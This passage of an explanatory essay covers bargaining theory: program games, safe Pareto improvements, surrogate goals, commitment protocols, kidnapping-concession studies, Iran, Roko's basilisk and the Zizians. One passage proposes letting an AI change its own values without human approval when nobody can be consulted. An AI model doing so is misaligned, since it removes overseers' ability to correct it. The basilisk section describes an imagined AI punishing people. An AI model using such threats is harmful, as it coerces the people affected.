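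Samin answers that the agent should respond to a demand the same way no matter when or why the other side made it. Making an exception for people who had committed early would give everyone a reason to commit early. An opponent who misjudged the agent does slightly worse than if she had cooperated, and the agent usually gives in, so on average neither loses much from the mistake. He also expects such mistakes to be rare, because no one gains by threatening an agent like this.

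That last claim depends on whom else the opponent might have met. At 97 percent, a driver who goes straight expects 1.85 from an agent that follows the rule, only 0.15 less than from a coin toss, but she gets 5 from anyone who always swerves. If she must commit before knowing whom she will meet, going straight pays once about 5 percent of drivers always swerve, even if all the rest follow the rule. Yudkowsky raised this point in the discussion of his 2013 post, where he said that the penalty has to be steep enough that a few exploitable agents don't make exploitation worthwhile. The agent can deter more blind commitment by swerving less often, but it then loses more to those who commit anyway:

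| Agent swerves | Average loss to a committed driver | Blind commitment pays if the share who always swerve exceeds | Policy beats always swerving if the share who commit blindly is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.97 | 5% | 50% |
| 95% | 5.95 | 43% | 38% |
| 90% | 10.90 | 71% | 23% |
| never | 100 | 97% | 3% |

At 95 percent, the rule still works when many more people always yield, but an agent following it loses about 2 more per committed driver. Yielding with a probability "slightly less" than break-even is therefore enough only against opponents who can examine the agent first. A bounded agent has to guess how likely everyone else is to yield, and nobody has shown how to derive the right margin from UDT or FDT. When a commenter asked for a formal theory that would produce Samin's results, another recalled Yudkowsky calling it an open problem.

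An opponent may also refuse to take part in the series of worsening offers that Yudkowsky proposed in 2013. DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems, Friendly and Clippy. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down, and doesn't mind conflict much. If Clippy agreed to the procedure, Friendly would have less to fear from a clash and might demand more, so Clippy declines. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded had Clippy declined, which is harder than proving what it will do. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines a related approach in which programs renegotiate after a clash.

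### When the stakes are very high

Never yielding to a committed driver makes a crash certain, while this rule leaves only a small risk of one. If the other driver would lose *L* in a crash, the agent has to risk one with a probability of at least 3/(5 + *L*). When both drivers would lose 1,000,000, that probability is about three in a million, and the agent loses only about 4 on average against a committed driver. Larger stakes therefore make disaster less likely, as long as the other side has as much to lose as the agent.

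The risk doesn't shrink if only the agent's stake grows. Suppose the agent would lose 1,000,000 in a crash and the other driver would lose 100. The agent still has to risk a crash almost 3 percent of the time, so it loses about 28,600 on average to a committed driver. The rule then does better than always swerving only if fewer than about one driver in 9,500 commits blindly. Opponents with little to lose are the most dangerous to refuse, and the rule makes the agent refuse them far more often than it would refuse opponents who would lose as much as it would in a crash.

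Small risks also add up. An agent that swerves 97 percent of the time has less than a 5 percent chance of avoiding a crash over 100 meetings with committed drivers. If one crash would destroy the agent, it can't make up the loss later. Its estimate of how often it will meet such drivers then matters more than the exact probability of swerving.

When the draw selects not swerving, the agent is in the same position as the woman in MacAskill's Bomb. It knows that the other driver won't swerve and that it could swerve and lose 1, yet its policy requires it to crash. MacAskill's objection still applies, although the situation arises about 33 times less often than it would if the agent never swerved. An agent that would draw again after an unlucky result has a policy of always swerving, so an accurate predictor will drive straight at it.

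## Conditional commitments that limit the damage

If an agent refuses with a calculated probability, bargaining will still sometimes fail, and each failure does its full damage. Agents that can verify each other's commitments can bargain as hard as before but arrange in advance for failures to do less damage. Each side's commitment has to depend on the other's, because if only one side softened its response, the other could exploit it.

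### Programs that read each other

The usual model is the program game, which Moshe Tennenholtz formalised in 2004. Each side submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's source code before it acts. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program, now nicknamed CliqueBot, back to 1984. With the payoffs in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, the results are as follows, with the row player's payoff first:

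| | Always cooperate | Always defect | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Always defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the other player submits CliqueBot, submitting it too earns 2, while any other program earns at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the game is played only once, and CDT agents can reach it too.

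CliqueBot is fragile because two versions that differ by a single character defect against each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes programs whose choices depend on the opponent's behaviour rather than its exact code. One cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Another cooperates with a small probability, say 5 percent, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two programs of this second kind meet, they simulate each other in a chain that ends after about 20 steps on average, and then both cooperate. With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, so the number of simulations could grow without end.

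Reading source code helps much less in games like Chicken, where several agreements are possible and each side prefers a different one. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's employer and 1 to the second's, slot 2 is worth the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get 0. If each assistant expects the other's program to give way to a firm demand, each submits a program that always chooses its own employer's favourite slot, and the meeting doesn't happen.

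### Improving a game without predicting it

The assistants could toss a coin between the first two slots, but an assistant that expected to win outright would refuse. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) avoids this problem by changing how all parties bargain so that each ends up at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. The parties can therefore accept it without agreeing on what would otherwise have happened.

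Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduce the idea with two countries that both want a desert containing oil. If one demands it and the other yields, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. If both yield, each gets 1. If both demand it, they go to war and each gets −3. Each country's parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgement it trusts more than its own.

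The countries could also press their claims without armies. Two unarmed countries that both demanded the desert would get 1 each, but an armed country could invade an unarmed one, so by default both arm. To change this, each parliament can tell its commission to consider only the unarmed options and to treat an unarmed clash as if it were as bad as war, provided the other parliament does the same.

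The commissions then face a game with the same structure and payoffs as the original, so they should make the same demands. But if both demand the desert, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. If each commission demands it a quarter of the time, as in the symmetric equilibrium, each country's average rises from 0.75 to 1. If each demands it half the time, the average rises from 0 to 1. The parliaments gain in both cases and don't need to know which frequency is right.

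Oesterheld and Conitzer's result assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption requires each commission to want to avoid the harmless clash, for instance because its pay depends on doing so. A commission that privately regarded the clash as harmless would demand the desert every time. Even under these assumptions, deciding whether a game has such an improvement is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast for large games.

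### A harmless target for threats

Surrogate goals apply a similar idea to threats. An agent adds a surrogate goal to its existing goals so that threats will target it and do less harm if carried out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 while working at the Center, which studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems. Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

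In the earlier extortion example, Alice can destroy Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000 not to. Suppose Bob has an agent handle such demands, and it gives in 70 percent of the time. On average, Alice then gains 0.7 × $1,000 − 0.3 × $500 = $550 by threatening Bob, and he loses 0.7 × $1,000 + 0.3 × $10,000 = $3,700.

Now suppose Bob makes his agent care about a worthless computer file as much as it cares about the $10,000. Alice can delete the file at a cost of $400, and the agent still gives in to threats against the file 70 percent of the time. Threatening the file earns her $580, so she prefers it to threatening the money. Bob's average loss falls to $700, because he loses nothing when she deletes the file.

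This works only if the agent is about as willing to give in to threats against the file as to threats against the money. If it gave in less than about 68 percent of the time, Alice would go back to threatening the money. If it gave in more often than before, threats would become more profitable and Bob would face more of them. Even in the example, the extra $30 might tempt a few more people to threaten him.

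A surrogate goal could also greatly reduce what an agent loses by refusing all threats. An agent that never pays loses $10,000 to an unconditional threatener who attacks the money, but nothing to one who attacks the file. But this works only if Alice knows about the file and believes that the agent cares about it. Someone who sends demands automatically, without learning anything about her victims, will keep threatening their money.

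### Renegotiating after a clash

Agents can also leave their goals alone and change what happens when their demands conflict. DiGiovanni and colleagues do this with renegotiation programs, which work as follows:

1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, follow the original program.
2. If it does, work out what the two original programs would do against each other.
3. If they would reach an efficient outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other, accept it.
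4. If they would clash, propose a less costly outcome. Take it if the other program proposes the same one, and otherwise let the clash go ahead.

In the meeting example, each program can still insist on its favourite slot, but propose slot 3 as a fallback if this fails. Each employer then gets 1 instead of 0. A fallback can also limit a conflict without preventing it. For example, two AI systems whose demands conflict might agree only that neither will use a doomsday device in the struggle that follows.

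DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if every program adds renegotiation, no agent ends up worse off than under the original programs. They also prove that each agent would choose to add renegotiation if it is certain that others won't punish its willingness to renegotiate and if it prefers renegotiation when the expected payoffs are equal.

The programs might still propose different fallbacks, which would recreate the original dispute. In a more elaborate version, each program announces a set of acceptable fallbacks, which can depend on the other side's program. If the sets overlap, the programs take the best outcome in the overlap. An agent can safely add fallbacks that give the other side no more than it would get from its own least preferred efficient outcome, or no more than it was going to get anyway. Such fallbacks give the other side no reason to bargain harder. If both agents add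 them, each is guaranteed at least its own least preferred efficient outcome.

In the meeting example, this guarantee is worth 1 to each side. If two countries are dividing territory worth 100 and any division is possible, each country's least preferred efficient outcome is for the other to get everything, so the guarantee is worth 0. That is still better than a war in which each would lose 50. The guarantee rules out mutual annihilation when both countries would rather give in completely. It can't be raised without stronger assumptions, because an agent that expects the other side to accept its favourite deal as a fallback has no reason to offer anything better.

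Yudkowsky's series of worsening offers gives the same guarantee when both sides use it. DiGiovanni and colleagues add a proof that each side would choose to take part. Their proof assumes that the agents know all the payoffs, commit independently, and can read each other's programs perfectly. Perfect reading lets each agent verify that the other isn't demanding more because of the offer, as Clippy feared Friendly would.

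### Promises that others can check afterwards

People and governments can't publish their source code, so in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for improvements that rely only on promises about visible behaviour, which courts or concern for reputation could enforce.

In the main example, two countries dispute part of a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If both make announcements, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, each gets −10. The countries could also agree to claim the whole seaway, one with its navy and the other by announcement, which would give the first 8 and the second −1. Neither would claim the whole seaway by default.

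Sauerberg and Oesterheld have each country write "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and both papers are revealed at the same moment. An earlier agreement translates the two papers into real acts, with the help of a public lottery, so that an original payoff of *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2. The winner of the dispute still gets 5, but the loser gets 2 instead of 0. Two announcements give 3.2 each, and two navies give −4 each instead of −10. (The paper prints −5.5 for the last case, but the formula gives −4, which the countries can achieve by tossing a coin between a naval clash and two announcements.)

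Because every payoff changes by the same formula, neither country has a new reason to write "navy". This holds only if the clash remains painful, so when both write "navy", they still fight half the time. An observer only has to check that the countries did what the papers and the lottery required. In the desert example, by contrast, each parliament had to know what really motivated the other's commission.

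The same paper shows that more improvements are possible if the parties can prove what they would have done by default. They can then commit to act on this information, and an improvement exists whenever the default might have led to an inefficient outcome.

### When softer conflict leads to higher demands

An agent may demand more if it expects to lose little from a clash. In the earlier demand game, two agents each demand 50 or 90 of 100 units. If each loses 50 in a clash, each makes the high demand 40 percent of the time in the symmetric equilibrium. The table shows each agent's expected payoff if renegotiation makes a clash less damaging, first with that 40 percent rate unchanged and then after both agents have adapted to the new payoffs.

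| Result of two high demands | Demands stay the same | Demands adapt |
|---|---|---|
| each loses 50 | 34 | 34 |
| each gets 0 | 42 | 18 |
| each gets 10 | 43.6 | 10 |

With a fallback of 0, adapting agents make the high demand 80 percent of the time and do worse than if they had never softened the conflict. With a fallback of 10, both agents always demand 90, because giving in to a high demand would also earn 10, so an agent loses nothing by demanding 90.

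The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 research agenda treats this as a central obstacle. It considers two conditions an agent might have to meet before others would agree to an SPI with it. Under participation independence, the agent demands the same amount whether or not the other side takes part. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that the other side wouldn't take part.

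An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second. For example, an agent that would otherwise demand 50 percent might demand 60 percent from everyone because it expects most of them to renegotiate. When it meets someone who doesn't renegotiate, its higher demand makes a real conflict more likely. The agenda leaves open whether the second condition is necessary.

It also identifies a weakness in the programs behind DiGiovanni and colleagues' guarantee. These programs offer their fallback unconditionally, so an opponent has little to lose by negotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional appears to fix this, but the Center had not yet confirmed that formally. Even with a conditional offer, others might bargain harder against any agent known to use SPIs, without examining its program closely enough to see that bargaining harder disqualifies them from the fallback.

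Players can also replace a destructive conflict with payments that leave them just as badly off. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies this to a game of Chicken in which a crash leaves each driver with −9. If only one driver dares, that driver gets 5 and the one who swerves gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. The drivers announce their choices instead of acting on them directly. If both announce "dare", they actually swerve and each pays 12 to an outsider, so each still ends up with −9 and neither has a reason to dare more often.

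The outsider buys the right to these payments in advance. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver dares one time in six, so both dare one time in 36, and the right to receive 24 is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. If the outsider pays that much and the drivers share it, each driver's average rises from 2.67 to 3, the most they could achieve by cooperating fully. The drivers mustn't learn the price before they choose, because they could infer from it how likely the outsider thinks a clash is. The scheme also assumes that they can pay any sum the agreement requires, so it can't replace a disaster worse than losing everything they own.

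Payments between the parties also made improvements much more common in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on randomly generated games. But most games with one such improvement have several, so the parties still have to agree on which to adopt. Payments tended to make agreement harder, because they let one side take more of the gain at the other's expense.

### Acting too late or committing too early

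According to the Center's agenda, surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already cares about the worthless file has a reason to be careful about how much it demands. If it sets its demands first, it can be reckless, because it knows that any threat it provokes will be aimed at something it doesn't yet care about. Others may then refuse to threaten the file.

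The theorems about renegotiation assume that the agents commit independently, so they don't directly cover an agent that moves first and announces its commitment. The Center reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without this assumption, but says it needs to check this more precisely. If the agent that moves second has a weaker incentive to accept an SPI, waiting too long could lose the chance to get one.

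An early commitment can also rule out an SPI. A system that has bound itself to demand 60 percent and fight anyone who refuses can't later agree to a milder fight. A sensible-looking safety rule could have the same effect. In the agenda's example, developers forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. An exception to the rule could let the AI adopt one when nobody can be consulted.

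Capable AI systems might discover and use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) without help. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this is likely, but not overwhelmingly so, because the systems or their developers could make a crude commitment first. It plans to test current models for such mistakes and to persuade AI companies to keep SPIs possible where this takes little effort. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) says that a very small staff is holding this work back.

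### Making commitments wait

A protocol nicknamed "boomerang" would give agents time to notice a clash before their commitments take effect. Agents register their commitments with a shared institution, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records the order of arrival. No commitment binds until the end of a fixed waiting period. Before then, each agent submits a sealed decision to keep or revoke its commitment. An agent can make its decision depend on another's only if it committed later.

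Suppose Alice and Bob play Chicken, where each loses 100 in a crash, a player who dares alone gains 10, and a player who swerves loses 20. Alice commits to dare, and Bob does the same a second later, before he hears about her commitment. Without a waiting period, they crash. Under the protocol, Bob can submit "revoke mine if Alice keeps hers". If she keeps hers, he loses 20 instead of 100, and if she revokes it, he still gains 10. Whatever she has decided, this is never worse for him than keeping his commitment unconditionally.

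Bob could still gain by being stubborn if Alice knew about it in time to back down. The protocol therefore seals the decisions and lets anyone who learns of one early revoke it. Another rule lets them improve on a hasty result. Bob could offer to call Alice the braver driver and pay her 1 if both stop. He would then lose 1 instead of 20, and she would get 11 instead of 10. But Alice can keep rejecting his offers in the hope of a better one until time runs out.

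An agent could get around the protocol in several ways. It could announce its decision publicly and have a trusted intermediary seal and submit it, so that others believe the announcement but nobody can prove they know what was sealed. It could bind itself outside the institution, unless the members penalize outside commitments. It could also refuse to back down after committing second, to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Making everyone anonymous would prevent this, but would also destroy the good reputations that help people cooperate.

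Sealing a decision also doesn't hide it from someone who can predict it. Suppose Alice can read Bob's source code. If he always backs down when she keeps her commitment, he loses 20. If he never backs down, he gains 10 when she foresees this and revokes hers, and loses 100 in a crash when she doesn't. An updateless Bob refuses to back down if his prior gives at least a 73 percent chance that she will adapt to him. A CDT Bob treats Alice's decision as already made and submits the conditional revocation, so the protocol prevents the crash more reliably between CDT agents than between updateless ones.

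### Which agents could use these methods

None of these methods requires FDT or UDT. Any agents that can make and verify suitable commitments could use the methods, and the proofs of the main results use ordinary assumptions about choice. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* says that each agent must either think its commitment is negligible evidence about the others' commitments or ignore such evidence, as a CDT agent does. It leaves open what happens when agents follow other theories and believe their choices are correlated.

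The theories differ in how much an agent has to change about itself to make such a commitment. If a CDT Bob only planned to pay for the worthless file, he would refuse once Alice threatened it, because he would lose nothing if she deleted it. She could foresee this and would threaten his money instead. So he has to bind himself, change what he wants, or hand the decision to an agent that cares about the file. A UDT agent can pay to protect the file without caring about it, for the same reason that it pays Parfit's driver after reaching the city, but Alice still has to be able to verify its policy.

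UDT doesn't remove the problem of timing, and the Center's agenda counts resolving to follow UDT as itself a commitment. An updateless agent that fixed its policy before considering renegotiation may have no provision for a rival's offer of a milder fight. A closed-minded agent would then fight at full force, while an open-minded one could accept the offer if its revised prior favoured doing so.

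## Governments and people who refused to give in

A government can announce that it won't pay kidnappers and keep to this when someone takes its citizens hostage, but it can't show the kidnappers a program that proves it will never pay. The United States has officially refused to make concessions to terrorist kidnappers since 1973. Researchers have compared outcomes for its citizens with outcomes for citizens of countries that pay, which makes this the best-measured case of a policy of refusing to give in to threats.

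*Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), a review for the RAND Corporation, traces the US policy of refusing concessions to kidnappers to President Nixon's answer to a question at a press conference, rather than to any comparison of alternatives. In 1969, guerrillas in Brazil kidnapped the US ambassador, and Brazil freed 15 prisoners to get him back. The United States did not object, since it held the host country responsible for protecting diplomats. In March 1973, the group Black September took American diplomats hostage in Sudan and demanded, among other things, the release of the man who had killed Senator Robert Kennedy. Nixon told the press conference that the government would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard the news, and hours later they murdered two Americans and a Belgian.

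### Whether concessions lead to more kidnappings

The main evidence for refusing comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They studied kidnappings by terrorists from 1978 to 2013 and compared three groups of victims' countries: the United States and the United Kingdom; the European Union without the United Kingdom; and ten countries known for making concessions (Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland). Eight of the ten are also in the EU, so the results for the last two groups largely describe the same countries.

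Jenkins reports how often kidnappers obtained concessions for each group's citizens:

| Nationality of the hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten conceding countries | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The countries differ less than their reputations suggest. Kidnappers got something in about a tenth of recent American cases, and in less than a quarter of cases from the ten conceding countries. Jenkins thinks the high American figure before 2001 may include concessions by other governments and secret ones by the United States.

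Brandt and colleagues assumed that kidnappings occur at random around an average rate, which can change abruptly at dates estimated from the data. They then estimated how kidnappers' past successes in negotiation affect that rate. They found that these successes led to 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 percent more over the whole period from 1978.

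The 87 percent figure is easy to misread because sources describe it differently. Horner (2016), in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, a university press release, presents it as a gap between countries that negotiated and countries that did not. In the passage that Jenkins quotes, it is the increase that the United States and the United Kingdom avoided by holding to their policy. The study's senior author, Todd Sandler, told Horner that a government that gives in to free one hostage should expect kidnappers to take roughly one more. He doesn't claim that refusing makes a country safe, since Americans were the most frequent victims and he expects them to remain so whatever their government does.

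### Why other studies found no effect

RAND's own research in the 1970s found little sign that refusing deters kidnappers, and Jenkins still finds the historical evidence thin. A University of Maryland database lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016: 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s, 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 to 2016. No effect of the 1973 policy stands out in such small numbers. The database also lists 149 British victims, 143 French and 108 German, so the two countries with the strictest policies, the United States and Britain, had the most victims.

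*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), from the think tank New America, similarly found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and its number of hostages. It covered 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001 by terrorists, militants and pirates, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British.

Such totals can't refute Brandt and colleagues, because the totals depend on how many of a country's citizens work in dangerous places and how much attention a hostage from that country attracts. The United States could have more victims than France and still have fewer than it would have if it paid ransoms.

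A more serious objection is that kidnappers may not choose victims by nationality. Jenkins cites a 2015 study from the military academy at West Point, which found that jihadist groups mostly seize victims opportunistically. France, which has a reputation for paying, saw no discernible rise in kidnappings. After 2001, al-Qaeda's kidnappers also operated in former French colonies in North Africa, where Europeans were easier to reach than Americans. Some of the increase that Brandt and colleagues attribute to ransoms may therefore be due to where the kidnappers operated. Their study also has only 84 American victims between 2001 and 2013, whereas New America has 225 between 2001 and 2016, partly because it includes victims of pirates.

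Jenkins gives three reasons why refusing might fail to deter, and each corresponds to a kind of threatener from the blackmail examples:

- **Kidnappers may not know the policy.** Remote tribal groups or lone individuals, some of them mentally impaired, carried out 18 of the 356 kidnappings.
- **They may not believe it.** In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon, and the kidnappers took more people while the trade went on. The US government also lets families and companies pay ransoms.
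- **They may not care.** Some groups want publicity, a shield against bombing, or an excuse to kill a hostage and blame the government. Refusing doesn't deprive them of any of these.

The evidence that giving in encourages kidnappers is somewhat stronger. After Brazil freed 15 prisoners for the American ambassador, guerrillas kidnapped three more diplomats, and by December 1970 they were demanding 70 prisoners for an ambassador. In Argentina the government refused but companies paid, so guerrillas turned from officials to executives, and ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The government's refusal may have protected its officials, but executives and their companies suffered instead. A victim who compares only his own losses from refusing and from giving in would count the refusal as a success.

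Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers and destroying their organisations reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions. In the United States, families routinely pay ransoms, yet ordinary criminals seldom kidnap for money because the police usually catch them. Someone known to pay can therefore be a poor target if the threatener expects a third party to punish them.

### What refusing costs the hostages

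Refusing also changes what happens to the people kidnappers still take. New America found that among hostages held by jihadist groups, 81 percent of those from EU countries other than Britain went free, compared with 33 percent of the British and 25 percent of the Americans. Islamic State released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria, but all four Americans died.

We can use these figures in the break-even condition for refusing blackmail, which compares the drop in threats with the added loss from each threat. By the highest estimate, conceding raises the number of kidnappings by 87 percent, so refusing is the better policy only if a kidnapping does less than 1.87 times as much harm when the government refuses as when it pays. The table starts from 100 hostages from a country that refuses, all taken by jihadists. It assumes that if the country conceded, its hostages would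 go free as often as those from the EU.

| Policy | Hostages taken | Freed | Not freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| Concede, with 26% more kidnappings | 126 | 102 | 24 |
| Concede, with 64% more kidnappings | 164 | 133 | 31 |
| Concede, with 87% more kidnappings | 187 | 151 | 36 |

On these assumptions, refusing leaves more hostages dead or captive, even by the estimate most favourable to it. But the last assumption is doubtful, because jihadists are especially hostile to the United States and might kill American hostages even if it paid. By the 87 percent estimate, refusing leaves fewer hostages dead or captive if more than about 40 percent of American hostages would never have gone free anyway. The recorded concessions also give some reason for doubt. Kidnappers obtained them in only about a fifth of EU cases, far below the share of EU hostages whom jihadists released.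 Either many deals stayed secret, or much of the difference in survival has other causes.

France resolved in 2010 to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues, and 12 of the 16 French deaths in New America's database came after that. But the change made both refusals and raids more common, and raids are dangerous, so the later deaths may not all result from refusing to pay.

The table also leaves out what kidnappers do with the money. Insight Threat Intel's *How Much Bang for the Buck?* summarises a 2025 study by Tim Lohse and Andreas Nyga, who compared attacks by two jihadist groups in West Africa between 2017 and 2023. After two ransom payments to one group, its attacks became more frequent or more intense within 90 days. Other payments had no such effect, and two cases are too few to estimate how many deaths a ransom causes.

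All of this research tests a policy, not a decision theory. A CDT government that expects more kidnappings also has a reason to refuse, because paying today would encourage the next kidnapper. FDT and CDT would disagree about a final hostage if no later kidnapper would learn what happened to them, and no study isolates such cases. An FDT government that cared only about hostages and believed the figures in the table would pay. It would refuse only if it also counted the other harms of ransoms and expected them to be large enough, or if it thought its hostages would seldom go free even if it paid.

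### Iran as an example of never yielding

The essay *Iran and FDT* (2026) calls Iran the closest real example of a state that follows the advice never to give in to threats, and argues that Iran is much worse off as a result. Decades of sanctions and bombing have ruined its economy and driven many of its richest and most educated citizens abroad. The essay gives three reasons why refusing to give in has not protected Iran.

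Iran's opponent keeps changing. A new American administration may have little expertise on Iran and may convince itself that Iran will yield this time, so the deterrent effect of past stubbornness partly disappears every four to eight years. Suppose a country loses 10 units by conceding to an administration and 50 by holding out against its pressure. Refusing is then the better policy only if fewer than one in five administrations would pressure a country known to refuse. By the author's account, the real share is much higher.

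The essay also argues that Iran's policy grew out of revolutionary ideology and the memory of the 1953 coup, and was never chosen as a commitment. The ruling faction might lose power if it appeared to submit to the United States. This origin needn't weaken deterrence, since an opponent only has to know whether Iran will yield. But a government constrained in this way can't make exceptions, whereas FDT recommends yielding to some threats. If submission would destroy the ruling faction, refusing may also be its best choice under CDT. The resulting harm to ordinary Iranians would then come from the faction's priorities rather than its decision theory.

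The last reason is that the United States has real interests in Iran's nuclear programme and the armed groups it supports, so its demands are not pure blackmail. When both sides have something at stake, a trade can leave each better off than mutual refusal. Iran made such a trade in 2015, when it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, but a new American president withdrew from the agreement in 2018. A change of administration can therefore remove the reward for compromise as well as the deterrent effect of refusing, which weakens the essay's case that Iran should have conceded more.

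A reply to the essay objects that FDT recommends refusing to give in only when opponents can simulate the agent well enough and act on what they find, which according to the reply almost never happens. The reply is right that FDT sometimes recommends giving in, for example to someone who would make the threat whatever the victim's policy is. But if opponents almost never meet the reply's condition, resistance to blackmail isn't much of a practical advantage. The condition is also too strict, because when giving in would be nearly as bad as the threatened harm, refusing is better even if the opponent is only slightly less likely to threaten agents who refuse.

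One country's history can show that a reputation for stubbornness doesn't guarantee safety, but we can't tell from it how much Iran lost by refusing, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The essay compares Iran with an imagined Iran that hired lobbyists and followed the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping's strategy of seeming harmless until it was strong. The imagined Iran might have prospered, or later administrations might have demanded more from it.

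### Roko's basilisk

Some people have worried about a blackmailer that doesn't exist yet. In 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko described a future AI that would punish people who had known it might come to exist but had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical creature that kills with a look, because only people who have heard the argument are supposed to be at risk. It can be set out in four steps:

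1. The AI would prefer to have come into existence sooner.
2. People today can work out how such an AI would behave.
3. If they expect it to punish those who don't help, some of them will help.
4. The AI therefore has a reason to follow a policy of punishing, and it carries out the punishments even though the help came long ago.

A CDT agent would reject the fourth step. Once the AI exists, punishing people uses resources and can't change when it was built. The threat therefore frightens only someone who believes the AI would choose its policy as an updateless agent does. The AI would have no reason to punish people who had never thought of it, because its policy couldn't have influenced them.

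The threat can work on a victim who doesn't follow FDT or UDT. A CDT agent who was convinced that the AI would punish him for not helping would have an ordinary reason to help. An FDT agent can also ask whether a policy of ignoring such threats would leave the AI with nothing to gain from them. The reasoning that makes the threat conceivable can therefore also justify ignoring it, as most defenders of these theories advise.

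The second step is the weakest. Parfit's driver can look at the man in front of her, but nobody can examine an AI that hasn't been built. Anyone who helps is responding to his own rough picture of the AI, and that picture would be the same whether or not the real AI later punished anyone. Nothing in his head corresponds to the AI's decision procedure, so by FDT's standard the AI gains nothing by carrying out the threat.

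LessWrong users have offered other reasons to ignore the basilisk. Giving in to one imagined extortionist would encourage others. Nobody knows which AI will exist or what it will want, and a rival AI might punish those who had helped the first. Advanced agents might adopt a general norm against extortion, since it wastes resources that they could share. Others compare the argument to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money by threatening a harm so large that even a tiny probability of it seems to justify paying.

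One user who was still afraid answered that the opposing possibilities needn't cancel out. More people have heard of the original basilisk than of any rival that punishes its helpers, so the original seemed more likely to the user, who thought even a 1 percent chance of torture by a superintelligence was too much to ignore. The user is right about cancellation. If someone regards the punishment as equivalent to losing $10 billion, a one-in-a-million difference between the two probabilities is worth $10,000. But CDT gives the same result for anyone who accepts these numbers, so the problem is trusting tiny differences between guesses when the imagined harm is enormous.

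A bounded agent can lose a lot this way even if no AI ever threatens it. A person who took the basilisk seriously might give away his savings or live in fear. A human manipulator could also tell the story to raise money for an AI project. He wouldn't need to predict his victims, and the AI would never need to exist.

### The Zizians

Some people blame decision theory for deaths linked to a small group that the police and the press call the Zizians, after Jack LaSota, who is known as Ziz. Ramer (2026), in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*, an Associated Press report from 24 June, describes six such deaths. One member died during an attack on a landlord in California, and the landlord was later killed. On New Year's Eve 2022, the parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, were shot dead at their home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025, a US Border Patrol agent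 and another member died in a shootout in Vermont.

LaSota's lawyers say that she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult. The table lists the charges that Ramer describes, none of which is a conviction:

| Defendant | Charge | Response or latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Michelle Zajko | murder of her parents, burglary and conspiracy (Pennsylvania) | prosecutor announced the charges in June 2026; she has denied killing them |
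| Michelle Zajko | providing the gun that killed the Border Patrol agent | case open in June 2026 |
| Teresa Youngblut | murder (Vermont) | pleaded not guilty; could face the death penalty |
| Jack LaSota | possessing a gun as a fugitive (federal court, Maryland) | will represent herself |
| Jack LaSota | obstructing the investigation into the Zajko killings, and disorderly conduct (Pennsylvania) | charged weeks after the killings |
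| LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank | trespassing, illegal possession of guns and drugs (Maryland) | case open in June 2026 |

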